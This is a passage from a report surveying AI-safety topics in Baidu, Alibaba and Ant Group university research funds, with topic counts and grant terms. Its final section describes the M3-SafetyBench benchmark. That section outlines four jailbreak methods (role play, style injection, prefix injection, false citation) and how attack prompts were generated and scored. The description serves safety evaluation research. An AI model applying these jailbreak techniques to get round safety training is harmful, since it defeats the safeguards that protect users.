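- Projects under headings 1 to 7, which run from deep learning theory to image and video generation, had to deliver at least one open-source result. The examples in the rules include code, models or tools built with PaddlePaddle, a prototype, and papers or patents that came out of using it.
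- Projects under heading 8, on data for fields such as finance, law and medicine, had to deliver a specialist dataset, a tool or agent built on Wenxin, and a report evaluating models with the dataset.

PaddlePaddle is a framework, not a model, so researchers can use it to study models from companies other than Baidu. Baidu's own acceptance tests, which CCF (2024) set out in that year's topic list, include such models. The tests for one research direction, on faster training, include results on "LLaMA and other representative large models", and LLaMA is Meta's. Those for another, on adapting software to different chips, list Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's ChatGLM among the models a winner could test.

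A safety project under the first seven headings could therefore have studied a model from one of Baidu's competitors. This is not certain, because the first review criterion mentions both PaddlePaddle and Wenxin, and a reviewer could have preferred an applicant who planned to use both. Under heading 8, the tool had to run on Wenxin.

The framework requirement still creates extra work for safety researchers. Most published code for attacking or interpreting language models uses PyTorch, a framework that Meta created. A group that wanted to build on such code would have to rewrite it for PaddlePaddle, then check that the new version gave the same results. That could take weeks without producing any new safety findings, although later researchers who use PaddlePaddle would benefit from the translated tools.

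Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes, while a researcher looking for jailbreaks can work by sending prompts and reading the answers. The 2024 rules don't specify what access to Wenxin a winner would get, so an openly available model run in PaddlePaddle would have been the safer choice for interpretability work.

### Safety topics from 2022 to 2024

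The 2020 and 2021 calls divided topics into open and semi-open, and the 2022 call added domain topics. In that year's list, open topics were broad research areas such as computer vision, while semi-open topics were tied to particular Baidu projects, such as making the company's software run on a new type of chip. The only domain topic concerned Baidu's voice assistant, Xiaodu. In 2023 and 2024, Baidu grouped the topics by subject instead.

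The table counts the suggested research directions under each topic or heading, because these are the smallest units that all three lists share. The five classes include only directions whose main purpose is safety. The last column covers directions that combine a safety aim with other aims. The table excludes data privacy, as does the count for Tencent.

| Year | All directions | Model safety | Reliability | Content safety | Agent security | Platform security | Safety as a lesser aim |
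|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Directions in 2022 were often a single sentence, while later ones usually have a description, recommended methods and an acceptance test. The percentages are therefore not very informative, but clearly no direction in 2023 or 2024 was mainly about safety. The two 2024 entries in the last column could be counted as model safety under a looser classification, since both mention alignment.

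#### Robustness and interpretability in 2022

The most direct invitation to do safety research came under deep learning theory in CCF's 2022 list. Baidu wanted researchers to work out more clearly how a network's data, features and structure affect its results, and to use this in model design and in tools that display the training process. It also wanted work on robustness, including attacks with adversarial examples and defences against them, to "strengthen the safety of deep learning applications". Finally, it wanted methods and standards for testing robustness in face recognition, text recognition, 3D detection and the division of images into labelled regions.

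This is a broad form of model safety, and applicants had a lot of freedom. There was no acceptance test, and a note at the top of the list allowed researchers to go beyond the suggested directions according to their background and interests. An applicant could have proposed a theoretical study of why adversarial examples work, or a practical test for face recognition systems.

The other model-safety direction was about data. Baidu, CCF and the Chinese Information Processing Society had started Qianyan, a collection of open Chinese-language datasets covering more than ten language tasks. The 2022 call invited new datasets for it, including some for "trustworthy" language processing, by which Baidu meant controllable, interpretable and robust. Baidu presented trustworthiness as one of the new challenges large models had brought. A dataset would suit a small grant, since other groups can keep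 using it after the project ends.

The reliability direction came from the Xiaodu topic. A voice assistant turns speech into text and then interprets the text, so if it mishears someone speaking from across a room, it can misunderstand what they meant. Baidu asked for ways to make the language model handle such transcription errors better. One suggestion was contrastive learning, which could train the model to treat a correct sentence and a misheard version of it as close in meaning. The word "robustness" in the description refers to reliability, since the topic doesn't involve an attacker.

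Three further directions included protection against impostors. For face recognition and image retrieval, the fund sought anti-fraud technology that could handle many kinds of attack. For speaker recognition, it sought ways to detect forgeries in finance and telecoms. All three directions were mostly about improving recognition, and the anti-fraud part was platform security.

Baidu also asked for technology that makes forgery easier. The speech topic included synthesizing a new speaker's voice from a small amount of recorded speech, and the vision topic included generating video of faces and transferring movements from one person to another. Neither of these directions had a task on labelling the output or preventing misuse.

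In a research direction on energy, Baidu proposed using reinforcement learning to make electricity grid scheduling more stable and robust as renewable sources join the grid. The word "robust" can also mislead here, because it refers to the grid. Baidu didn't ask how to keep the learning system itself from taking dangerous actions.

#### What replaced them in 2023

Baidu rewrote the list in 2023 around large models. Speech and recommendation lost their own sections, and the work on voice forgery and face recognition disappeared with the change. The interpretability and robustness direction and the trustworthy-language datasets were also dropped. The change doesn't fully explain the loss of the interpretability and robustness direction, because its heading survived, as did the directions listed on either side of it in 2022, on optimisation and low-precision training.

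The clearest protective aim in CCF's 2023 list is privacy. Baidu wanted a more efficient way to train and deploy models in PaddlePaddle without leaking users' data, and measures to keep users' models and data secure at each stage. It recommended two approaches:

- In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own records and passes on updates to the model. Hospitals could use this to build a diagnostic model together without exchanging patient files.
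- In encrypted training, the data stays encrypted while the model learns from it. The researcher would have to find an encryption method that lets the computation work and still gives a usable prediction at the end.

Winners had to build a prototype with PaddlePaddle and test it on some typical tasks. The direction's title, on extending the framework's capabilities, was almost unchanged from 2022. That year, the direction covered support for many other methods, including quantum machine learning and federated learning. Neither privacy nor federated learning appears in the 2024 list.

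Alignment first appeared in 2023, in a research direction on training data. Baidu reasoned that the data used for instruction tuning and alignment determines how well a model displays its abilities and whether it is "consistent with human values". The suggested work was less ambitious, and covered building broader datasets, checking their quality, finding the best mix and testing the data and model for defects. The target was an improvement of at least 10 per cent in a measure Baidu calls "G:B", probably the ratio of better to worse answers. A scholar could have tested for harmful answers, but could equally have spent the year improving a model's essays or mathematics.

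Baidu also asked for a system to evaluate language models "objectively, comprehensively and efficiently", with tests of varying difficulty and automatic scoring. This wording would include safety evaluation, but the acceptance test covered a model's abilities and did not mention harmful requests or resistance to attack. Under another direction, Baidu asked for a model that could plan tasks and call at least five outside tools, and counted 70 per cent accuracy as good enough for initial use. No task covered what should happen in the other 30 per cent of cases, when the model might call the wrong tool or pass it the wrong instruction.

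The only remaining mention of interpretability was one line in a vision topic, where Baidu suggested combining it with methods that learn to divide up images from incomplete labels. This was meant to make labelling cheaper, since outlining every object in a picture takes far longer than naming what is in it.

#### Alignment and a protein model in 2024

Alignment became more prominent in 2024. Baidu's topic list made four suggestions for research on training foundation models, one of which was new alignment algorithms. It named the usual methods, such as instruction tuning, reward models and learning from preferences, as well as "SuperAlignment", which generally refers to the problem of aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them. Baidu did not explain the term further and described the aim as improving the aligned model's abilities.

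The acceptance criteria gave applicants another good reason to choose a project that would also raise performance. Research under this direction had to use PaddlePaddle, markedly improve results on at least 20 typical application tasks, have practical value and support use on a cloud platform for large models, although the final contract could set other terms. A method for training a model to admit when it was unsure or to report its own mistakes might be a real advance in alignment and still leave the scores on those 20 tasks unchanged, or lower some of them.

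The direction on data kept its sentence about human values but listed three different methods. The first was to make models better critics of other models' output, so that automatic evaluation would agree more closely with human judgement. This overlaps with safety research on model critics, which could help people supervise more answers than they can read. The second was to find a model's defects automatically, produce data to correct them and let the model improve itself in repeated rounds. The third was to learn from users' feedback, which may teach a model to flatter its users. Baidu didn't ask applicants to guard against that. The target was again a gain of at least 10 per cent, this time in measures such as the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people or a model judge the new answer better.

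This was probably the most flexible part of the 2024 list for a safety researcher, who could decide which defects to look for. Its acceptance test didn't mention PaddlePaddle, although the fund's general rules still applied.

The fund made agents a separate research direction in 2024. Baidu wanted new designs for single agents and groups of agents, tests of abilities such as planning and memory, and better training algorithms. The tests were to cover whether an agent follows instructions, which is somewhat relevant to safety. Baidu did not ask for work on identity checks, limits on what an agent may do, or defences against hidden commands.

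The most detailed interpretability work on any of the three lists is in biology. Baidu wanted to "open the black box" of a protein language model, which learns patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. Researchers were to extract recurring "words" from the model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a sequence it relates to one another. This vocabulary should cover on average 80 per cent of the test data and help scientists design new proteins. Baidu said that people's understanding of how large models work is still at an early stage. The methods could help people study other models, but the project is for protein design, so it isn't counted as model safety.

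Heading 8 could have supported work on factual errors because it covered law, medicine and finance. A winner had to work with at least one outside institution or company and collect at least 50,000 items in at least three forms, such as text, images and sound. The winner also had to build a tool on Wenxin with at least three core functions, and training a base model on the new data had to improve the model's accuracy or similar measures. An applicant could have included a test for invented court cases, but Baidu didn't suggest one, and hallucination does not appear in any of the three lists.

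The 2023 and 2024 lists also have no direction on detecting generated images or video, although both include several on producing them. *Anquan* appears only once in the 2024 list, in a fluid mechanics topic about getting large vehicles launched underwater to leave the water safely.

### Awards and later rounds

The first round drew more than 200 proposals and produced 23 awards, according to CCF's 2021 notice, a success rate of at most 11.5 per cent. Winners came from institutions including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. CCF listed the fields as machine learning theory, AI frameworks and compilers, edge and distributed computing, vision, language, recommendation and medical AI, among others. CCF did not name safety, but a project on adversarial examples could easily have fit under theory or vision.

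There is no confirmed Songguo project on large-model safety or on trustworthy AI more generally. A brief search found no list of individual winners for any round and no paper on trustworthy AI that acknowledges the fund. This is weak evidence that such projects don't exist. The 2022 call in particular could have funded work on robustness, and papers from it might mention the fund only in a short line at the end.

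The July 2024 call is also the latest known. The next one would normally have followed in summer 2025, around the time the 2024 winners were due to defend their results. Baidu may have ended the fund, renamed it or published later calls somewhere less visible.

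## Alibaba Innovative Research and its fund for young scholars

Alibaba has paid for university research through at least four programmes. The oldest is Alibaba Innovative Research (AIR), which the company launched in 2017 for universities worldwide. In 2021 Alibaba and CCF set up a fund for young scholars under the same name. By 2024 CCF also had funds with Alibaba's advertising arm, Alimama, and its cloud database business, Yaochi. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, has its own funds.

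AIR began as a looser arrangement than the Tencent and Baidu competitions. In 2018 it had more than 50 partner universities and eight research areas, including security, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Alibaba’s Global Innovation Program Is Accelerating AI Research with 50+ Universities*. Alibaba planned to share real business problems, define the research questions with academics, and work on them jointly. Liao (2020) reported in *Alibaba's AIR Program Solicits This Year’s Projects* that more than 100 universities and institutes had taken part by 2020, including nearly 30 of the world's top 100 universities. That year's call covered twelve areas, again including security.

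| Programme | Latest known call | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | June 2020 | 12 research areas |
| CCF-AIR fund for young scholars | May 2022 | 13 topics |
| CCF-Alimama fund | May 2024 | 10 topics on large models |
| CCF-Alibaba Cloud Yaochi fund | May 2024 | 8 topics on databases |

It is unclear whether any of the four still ran in 2025 or 2026.

Alibaba also funds CCF itself. When CCF (2023) gave the company its Outstanding Contribution Award for 2022, it said Alibaba had given it more than 11 million yuan in support over the years and that Alibaba staff sit on its standing council and committees. The total covers all purposes, so it doesn't show how much went to research grants.

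### Terms of the 2022 fund for young scholars

CCF opened the second batch of 2022 topics on 11 May and closed applications on 5 June (CCF, 2022). Applicants applied through the website of DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. Results were due by the end of June, which left the panel less than four weeks to review applications.

Despite the fund's name, the call had no age limit. Applicants needed a full-time post at a university or research institute in any country and had to be able to lead a team of students. CCF members had priority over equally good candidates.

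Each grant was worth up to 300,000 yuan for one year, 50% more than the largest Rhino-Bird or Songguo grant. The typical grant may have been smaller. Alibaba could renew its support for projects that went well, but the call didn't specify an amount or procedure for renewals, and it didn't set the number of grants. One grant of the maximum size for each of the 13 topics would have cost 3.9 million yuan.

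The reviewers had four criteria:

- the value, novelty and feasibility of the research
- how well the proposal matched Alibaba's need, as described in the topic
- the applicant's plan and the value of the results to be delivered
- the academic record of the applicant and the team

The match with Alibaba's need was thus separate from the quality of the research. For example, if Alibaba had asked for a tool that traces videos on certain websites, a proposal to study why such tools fail on unfamiliar websites might be original and feasible but still lose marks on the second criterion. It is uncertain how many marks it would lose, because the call gave no weights.

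Winners could deliver papers, books, patents, a project report, a prototype with source code, or a demonstration, depending on the project. Unlike Tencent and Baidu, Alibaba negotiated ownership of papers, code and patents in each project's contract, so academics applied without knowing whether they could release their code.

The rest of the process, from the contract with CCF to the final defence, was similar to Tencent's. Winners couldn't pass the project to a colleague, and declining a grant required a statement with the university's official stamp.

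### How Alibaba wrote a topic

CCF also published a list of nine topics that appears to date from late 2021. The list doesn't name a fund, but it links to the same application website, so it probably belongs to an earlier round of the fund for young scholars. Each topic on both lists has a background, a set of targets, and related research subjects.

The first of the nine topics, a good example of the format, is edge computing, which means processing data on or near the device that collects it instead of in a distant data centre. As background, an Alibaba team that makes audio and video equipment described a conference terminal with six cameras and 32 audio inputs. No existing chip for such devices could handle this data well enough, and a powerful one from Nvidia cost about 400 dollars. The team hoped to "overwhelm competitors' products" by connecting several chips so that software could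 use them as one pool of computing power.

The targets were more specific than the fund's terms. The winner had to supply designs for connecting the processors, source code for the interface and communication between chips, and a system for distributing work among them. The last target was one or two papers in CCF category A venues, the top grade in the society's ranking of conferences and journals, or in leading venues "recognised by Alibaba". An academic who planned to publish in a specialist journal outside category A would have had to check whether Alibaba accepted it.

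Six of the 22 topics on the two lists required a specific number of papers. A topic on translating speech and images with few training examples required two or three papers in category A or B and the same number of patent applications. The system also had to reach, on Alibaba's own business data, at least 90 per cent of the translation score of a system trained on a full set of labelled examples. A topic on network chips required one category A paper, one patent and source code.

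Other topics had no paper quota but were equally demanding. Alibaba expected a video encoder project to deliver a 25 per cent gain in compression over common chips, two patent applications and quarterly progress reports. One year is short for such work, particularly if a paper must also pass review at a top conference.

### Safety topics on the three lists

The table applies the five classes to the 2024 Yaochi list and the two lists linked to AIR. It leaves out data privacy, as the counts for Tencent and Baidu did.

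| List | All topics | Model safety | Reliability | Content safety | Agent security | Platform security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-topic list, apparently 2021 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CCF-AIR, second batch of 2022 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yaochi, 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the 22 AIR topics (9 per cent) were about safety in the broad sense, compared with 14 to 18 per cent of the topics on Tencent's lists. Eleven, four on the first list and seven on the second, were about storage, networks, data centres and other cloud infrastructure, ranging from solid-state drives to satellite links. Including the video encoder and a topic on neural networks for battery-powered devices brings that total to 13.

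The lists therefore reflect Alibaba's position as a cloud provider more than its use of AI. Alibaba may also have published other batches in 2021 and 2022, so the lists may not represent the whole fund.

#### Tracing where a video came from

The growth of video on Alibaba's services, including the streaming site Youku and live shopping broadcasts on Taobao, prompted the content-safety topic in CCF's list of 13. Alibaba worried about piracy, fake or tampered video streams, and harmful material such as pornography and violence. It doubted that one method could handle all of these and narrowed the topic to problems connected with a video's origin.

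Researchers were to identify which platform a user's video had come from. Platforms usually compress uploaded videos, which can leave traces in the file. A clip downloaded from one platform and posted on another may carry traces of both compressions. Alibaba suggested research on detecting repeated compression, recognising logos and reconstructing a chain of edits.

The winner had to build a crawler to collect videos, assemble a dataset, and develop a method for extracting useful features and an algorithm for identifying the source. Alibaba wanted the algorithm to be "feasible and effective" but set no minimum accuracy.

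Such a tool would help find pirated films. It would help less against violence or false claims, because a harmful video can be an original upload with no earlier platform to trace. The suggested subjects also include removing the traces of editing. Researchers need to study this to learn how easily someone could fool a detector, but the same methods would help pirates.

#### Photographs of confidential screens

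The platform-security topic in the 2022 batch is about employees who leak data by photographing or filming a screen. A company can hide a digital watermark in the screen's display and use it to trace a leaked picture. Alibaba pointed out that a careful leaker can erase the watermark, or disguise the photograph by blending it into another image, before sending it out. Many companies let staff copy and send photographs freely, so the picture may go unchecked.

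Alibaba divided the work into two problems. The first was to recognise an image as a photograph of a screen, even after someone had cropped, resized or recompressed it or sent it through several social media services. This is the closest either list comes to adversarial robustness, since the detector has to withstand someone trying to defeat it. But the topic is hiding traces in pictures, and Alibaba didn't ask for a study of adversarial examples or of attacks on AI models in general.

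The second problem was to decide whether the photograph was suspicious. The system would read the text in the image, classify its content, and analyse what the person did before and after taking the photograph. It should then distinguish an employee who photographs an error message for the help desk from one who photographs a customer list. Alibaba did not set a limit on false accusations or include a task on protecting the privacy of monitored staff.

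#### Knowledge inside language models

One topic uses probing, a method from interpretability, to improve another model's results. Language models pick up facts during training, and researchers can probe a model to find out which ones it contains. Alibaba's team reported that a probe revealed a strong link between the words "Beijing" and "capital". When the team extracted such links and gave them to a second model as separate input, that model's results improved by more than 10 per cent.

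The intended use was to turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. If a user asks about the capital and the table contains only the name Beijing, a system that matches words by fixed rules will not connect the two.

Alibaba wanted faster and more accurate probes, since the computation that popular methods need grows with the square of the input size. It also wanted ways to combine a model's knowledge with that of human experts, including where the two conflict. A method that finds such conflicts could help people check what a model has learned, but the targets were first place on a public test of common sense, with a 2 per cent gain over the best existing system, and record results on more than ten other datasets. The topic therefore falls outside the five classes, as does Baidu's work on protein models.

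#### Privacy, emotions and faces

The clearest privacy target is in the nine-topic list, under search for AliExpress, Alibaba's shopping site for customers abroad. The site had users in more than 200 countries and regions, so Alibaba had to take account of European privacy rules and Russian limits on exporting data. Alibaba suggested federated learning, a method also on Baidu's lists. The winner had to deliver a prototype for protecting users' privacy, new methods for indexing products, and a search algorithm that predicts what people in each country want to buy.

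Another topic on the same list was emotion recognition for Alibaba's smart speaker, Tmall Genie. Alibaba proposed combining sound with video and images of the user. A speaker that recognised fatigue could, for example, choose quieter music. Recording users in this way raises a privacy problem, but none of the targets or suggested subjects deals with consent or with how long the company would keep the recordings.

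The 2022 batch also has a topic on realistic 3D people for online shopping. Its suggested subjects include transferring expressions to another face and generating talking heads, which can also be used to make fake videos of real people. Alibaba asked for high quality and real-time speed but not for labels or other protections against misuse.

### The two funds of 2024

CCF and Alimama launched their fund in Ningbo on 18 May 2024. Alimama Tech's *CCF‑Alibaba Mama Technology Fund Launch and Large‑Model Forum (May 18, 2024)* describes ten topics in four directions, all on large models. The areas it names are search and recommendation in online shopping, generation aided by specialist knowledge, and legal services. According to a second summary of the announcement, the keynote speaker, Zhang Qi of Fudan University, discussed how to raise a model's score on a particular task from 70 to 90.

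This fits a fund for improving applications. A topic on legal services could well include hallucination, and one on specialist knowledge could involve using that knowledge to correct false statements. But the areas are too broad to sort into the five classes without the titles of the ten topics. The size of the grants is also unknown.

CCF (2024) gives the full list of topics for the Yaochi fund. All eight are about databases, and applicants could propose work on one or more of the directions under a topic. The last topic, on database security and operations, has two directions on security, two on finding faults and two on allocating computing resources, so it counts as platform security only because security comes first.

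The first security direction is encrypted databases, which keep records encrypted even while processing a query. With such a database, a hospital could store patient files with a cloud company whose staff can't read them. Encryption slows the database down, and Alibaba wanted a better theory of the balance between speed and protection. The second direction is verifying that secure computation gives correct results and keeps working when something goes wrong.

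Hallucination comes up in a topic on using large models to run databases. Alibaba wanted to train a specialist model on high-quality instructions and hoped that more accurate data would eliminate false answers. Alibaba also wrote of "aligning" the model, but with the needs of practical applications. Reliability was one of several aims, and the main one was to outperform general-purpose models in the specialist model's field.

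In this topic Alibaba also proposed groups of AI agents that would observe a database, make decisions and act on them. They could diagnose faults and adjust settings. Alibaba didn't suggest any work on permissions or on undoing an agent's changes, even though a wrong diagnosis might slow down or stop a customer's service.

### Identifying the funded projects

It is unclear whether these calls led to any funded safety projects. Under the 2022 rules, CCF was to publish the results on its website, and winners had to include the words "Sponsored by CCF-Alibaba Innovative Research Fund For Young Scholars" in their papers and books. Contracts were due in July and August 2022, so most papers from that batch would have appeared in 2023 or later. Searching CCF's website for the results and publications for the sponsorship wording would show whether anyone won a grant for tracing videos or detecting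 photographed screens.

A search for the shorter phrase "Alibaba Innovative Research" would also find papers from the wider AIR programme, which is four years older than the CCF fund. Papers from the two need to be counted separately because only the CCF fund has the terms described above. An Alibaba co-author is even weaker evidence of support from the fund, since the paper may have come from an internship or a joint laboratory rather than an open competition.

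## Ant Group's funds with CCF and CAAI

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, pays for university research through two open funds. It set up the first with CCF in 2020 for topics across computer science, from databases to face recognition. The second, with CAAI, focuses on AI.

By August 2025 the CCF fund had supported more than 150 projects with over 50 million yuan, according to AntTech's *Explore the 2025 CCF‑Ant Research Fund* (2025). That is roughly 330,000 yuan per project and, if there was one round a year from 2020 to 2024, about 30 projects a year. The notice is a condensed English version of a post from Ant's technology account, which the site BestHub republished. Its topic titles may be loose translations of those in the official call.

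### Terms

The 2020 figures below come from that year's call by CCF and Ant, and the 2021 figures from CCF (2021). The terms of the CAAI fund come from NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026), a notice to the university's staff. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| | CCF-Ant, 2020 | CCF-Ant, 2021 | CCF-Ant, first batch of 2025 | CAAI-Ant, 2026 |
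|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 29 | 51 | 50 | 26 |
| Grant (yuan) | 150,000–500,000 | 250,000–400,000 | unknown | 300,000 |
| Planned total (yuan) | 5 million | at least 6 million | unknown | unknown |
| Deadline | 10 August | 19 August | 25 August | 30 June |
| Membership of the society | an advantage | an advantage | an advantage | compulsory |

In 2021 the minimum budget would have paid for 15 to 24 grants, fewer than half the number of topics. Ant allowed for spending more, but many of that year's topics may have received no grant. In 2025 it planned up to 50 projects, enough for one per topic. Funding all 26 topics of the CAAI round once would cost 7.8 million yuan.

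Both funds pay for one year and can renew support for projects that go well. Applicants need a full-time post at a university or research institute, and the 2025 and 2026 rounds exclude postdoctoral researchers. CAAI also requires a doctorate or the right to supervise graduate students. The CCF fund is meant for young scholars, but its rules for 2020 and 2021 had no age limit.

In those two years, reviewers used the same four criteria as Alibaba's 2022 fund for young scholars, including how well the proposal matched the company's needs. Each contract specified who owned the results. Winners could also spend 3 to 12 months at Ant as visiting scholars and send students there as interns.

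### Trustworthy AI in 2020 and 2021

From the first round, Ant asked for research on the safety of AI models. The 2020 topic list from CCF and Ant includes two such topics, each with a business reason.

One topic was interpretable machine learning for finance. Ant saw three obstacles to using black-box models in a high-risk industry: their reliability is hard to verify, they can't make good use of experts' experience, and the public and the government increasingly expect automated decisions to be fair, transparent and accountable. Researchers could explain existing models, such as image classifiers and the language model BERT, or build interpretable ones that perform about as well. Lenders could use either approach to explain a rejection to a customer or regulator.

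The other topic was titled "machine learning model safety". Ant was already using AI to check customers' identities, assess damage to cars and process insurance claims. Ant noted that a model can beat people at recognising faces and still fail on an altered image that a person would read correctly. The goal was to prove where a model's decisions are safe, then confirm the proof by experiment. For a face check, this could mean proving that no change to a photograph below a certain size will make the model accept the wrong person. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks the tester tries, such a proof would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Ant set no quota of papers or patents for this topic.

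A third topic was detecting financial risk from networks of users and companies, which included making the detection model robust against criminal gangs. The main purpose was to protect Ant's services, so the topic counts as platform security.

CCF and Ant's 2021 list included a topic with "trustworthy AI" in its title. They described the background broadly, writing that deep learning systems should withstand adversarial examples, and that researchers should find ways to test and verify the systems' safety with provable guarantees and look for practical new attacks on models in real use. The topic's two targets were much narrower, and both concerned fraud. One was to make models that find criminal groups hold up better as those groups change. The other was to model the contest between criminals and Ant's risk controls as a game in which each side adapts to the other.

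Another 2021 topic covered explaining risk decisions in credit and anti-money-laundering work. Ant wanted to store its experts' knowledge as a graph and use it to generate a written justification for each decision. The topic's three targets all concern text generation, and none includes a check that the justification matches the model's actual reasons. Tencent's 2025 moderation topic has the same gap.

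Ant also wanted research on attacks against face payment. The work included detecting unknown kinds of attack and recognising whether a customer intended to pay, even without the customer's active cooperation. Other topics in the security section included the safety of computer vision models and privacy in deep learning.

Neither call was devoted to trustworthy AI, and both came before ChatGPT. It is unclear whether any call from 2022 to 2024 was devoted to trustworthy AI or the safety of large models.

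### Safety topics in the 2025 CCF-Ant call

Eight of the 50 topics in AntTech's notice, or 16 per cent, concern safety in the broad sense. The classification rests on titles alone.

| Class | Topics in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Model safety | Attack and defence research on AI face-swapping and on liveness checks against high-definition screens |
| Reliability | Evaluating and monitoring retrieval-augmented generation (RAG); verifying the reliability of embodied agents |
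| Content safety | None |
| Agent security | None |
| Platform security | Real-time detection of unsafe blockchain transactions; post-quantum protocols; container security; secure containers on RustOS; code contracts for a secure operating system |

The table leaves out credit risk and about eight topics on computing with encrypted data, which mainly serve privacy. It also leaves out two topics on finding errors in RustOS, apparently an operating system written in the programming language Rust. A looser count could include these two under platform security, since attackers often exploit such errors.

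AntTech lists "AI security" among the themes of the 26 topics in the call's AI section, but only the title on face-swapping clearly fits. This topic continues the earlier work on face payment. An attacker could use face-swapping software to put the victim's face on their own moving head and show the result on a sharp screen to a payment terminal's camera. The image would blink and turn on request, so a check that relies on movement could fail. Like Tencent's 2020 liveness topic, this one counts as model safety because the recognition model is under attack, but it could also go under platform security.

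In July 2025, Ant and two other organisations also launched a contest, separate from the fund, for detecting fakes in images, video and audio, as Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025) announced. The organisers linked the growing risk to the spread of large models in finance, health care and other fields. The prizes totalled more than 120,000 US dollars, about two and a half times the CCF fund's average grant.

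Customers may lose money if a financial assistant that uses RAG to look up documents retrieves last year's terms for a fund or misreads the right page. Monitoring matters because the documents keep changing after the developers have tested the system. The topic on embodied agents, AI systems that control a physical body such as a robot, has no obvious connection to payments. It is in a part of the call about designing hardware and software together.

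The platform-security topics are about protecting the systems that move money. Blockchain transfers are hard to reverse, so Ant has reason to detect suspicious ones as they happen. Post-quantum protocols would keep payments secure against future quantum computers. Containers isolate programs that share a server, so an intruder who takes over one can't easily reach the others.

Several other topics would give AI systems more to do in finance and customer service. Ant wanted agents that operate screens for customer service staff, a model that plans users' debts, and platforms on which many agents work together. No title mentions permissions, spending limits or hidden commands, though the full descriptions may include work on them.

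### Safety topics in the 2026 CAAI-Ant call

Two of the 26 topics on the 2026 list are about safety, and both are in the section on agents. The other sections are on foundation models and on token efficiency and world models. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, and a world model predicts how an environment will change.

The first topic is "A Multi-Dimensional Controllability Evaluation Framework for Reliable and Controllable AI Agents". It counts as model safety because it concerns whether an agent does what people intend. NYU Shanghai gives only the title, so the dimensions are unknown. For an agent that can pay bills, useful dimensions would be whether it stays within a spending limit, asks before making an unusual transfer and stops when the user tells it to. The topic could be closer to reliability if Ant mostly wants agents that follow a fixed business procedure without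 mistakes.

The second is about reliability, specifically consistent reasoning and fewer hallucinations in "deep research" systems, which search many sources and write a report. Errors are harder to find in these systems than in a chatbot, because a false figure from an early search can shape the rest of the report. In an investment report, one wrong profit figure could lead to a wrong valuation and then to wrong advice, even if every later step is correct.

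A few other titles come close:

- A topic on precise numerical understanding in finance would reduce a costly kind of error, but the title describes an ability, so the count leaves it out.
- A topic on mental health support based on a model's long-term memory would need strong safeguards for people in crisis. The title doesn't mention any.
- Two topics are about models and agents that keep improving through feedback or by themselves. Such a system could pass a safety test and behave differently a month later, but neither title includes renewed testing.
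- The "controllable" generation of infographics is about control over a picture's details.

Face recognition, fraud and attacks on models are all missing from the list. Ant may have left these to the CCF fund.

### M3-SafetyBench

The clearest safety result that Ant helped fund is a test for Chinese-language models, which Yang, Cheng and colleagues describe in *M3-SafetyBench*, published in the journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. They acknowledge grant CAAI-MYJJ 2024-02 from the CAAI fund, and "MYJJ" almost certainly stands for *mayi jijin*, "Ant fund". They also acknowledge five other grants, three from NSFC and one each from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation and a talent programme of the China Association for Science and Technology. How much of the work Ant's grant supported is unknown.

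The eleven authors come from Beijing Jiaotong University, the China University of Labor Relations, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a Beijing key laboratory and a company called PeopleAI. None gives Ant as an affiliation. The benchmark doesn't cover finance, which they list with medicine and law as an area for later work, so the paper offers little evidence that Ant's call had a financial purpose.

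#### Content safety and functional safety

Yang and colleagues divide the benchmark into two parts. "Content safety" covers what a model writes, so of the five classes it falls mostly under model safety and partly under reliability. "Functional safety" covers the software and hardware around the model, which is mainly platform security. Testers look for four kinds of weakness: exposed data, flaws in the model's code or ways to steal its parameters, holes in the system that runs it, and breaches of laws or industry standards.

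The content part has 30 scenarios, 20 general and 10 from education. Half test factual knowledge, such as how HIV spreads, what the law is or how the Communist Party is organised. The other half are open questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination, ideology and privacy. A separate set of about 6,000 prompts tests whether a model refuses prompts on politics, pornography, weapons and violence, and unknown links or private data.

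| Education scenarios with a right answer | Education scenarios with open questions |
|---|---|
| Ideological and political education | Help for teachers |
| Facts about Chinese education | Psychological counselling |
| Education policy and law | Protection of minors |
| Educational theory | School bullying |
| Sex education for adolescents | |
| Teachers' professional ethics | |

For the knowledge questions, people selected reliable texts such as laws and textbooks. A language model turned statements from these texts into questions and wrote nine wrong answers for each. The team then added ten more wrong answers from a common pool, making 20 options, so guessing would score about 5 per cent. Some of the open questions came from public datasets, and a model wrote the others from news reports and teaching cases.

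#### Four kinds of attack

The team also rewrote open questions from ten of the scenarios as jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training:

- Role play tells the model to answer as a certain character.
- Style injection demands a particular format or tone.
- Prefix injection puts meaningless text before the question or makes the model start its answer with set words.
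- False citation adds an invented reference to a book, paper or standard, because models tend to trust authorities.

For the first three attacks, a language model rewrote an original question, guided by an example of the attack. The team scored how aggressive the result was, tried again if the score was too low, and discarded questions that never scored high enough. For false citations, the model extracted the harmful idea from the question, invented a source for it and combined the two.

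Yang and colleagues say the whole dataset has over 170,000 items, including 98,000 attack prompts. But their counts by scenario add up to about 150,000 attack prompts and 191,000 items in all. The larger number of attack prompts fits the stated total better.

#### Scoring

A simple rule marks the multiple-choice answers. Oddly, replies that choose no option or several count as correct, but they made up less than 1 per cent. A fine-tuned language model labels each reply to the open questions and attacks as safe, unsafe or disputed, with an explanation. Disputed replies count as safe, so the scores are generous. A model also identifies refusals, because a search for words like "sorry" would miss many.

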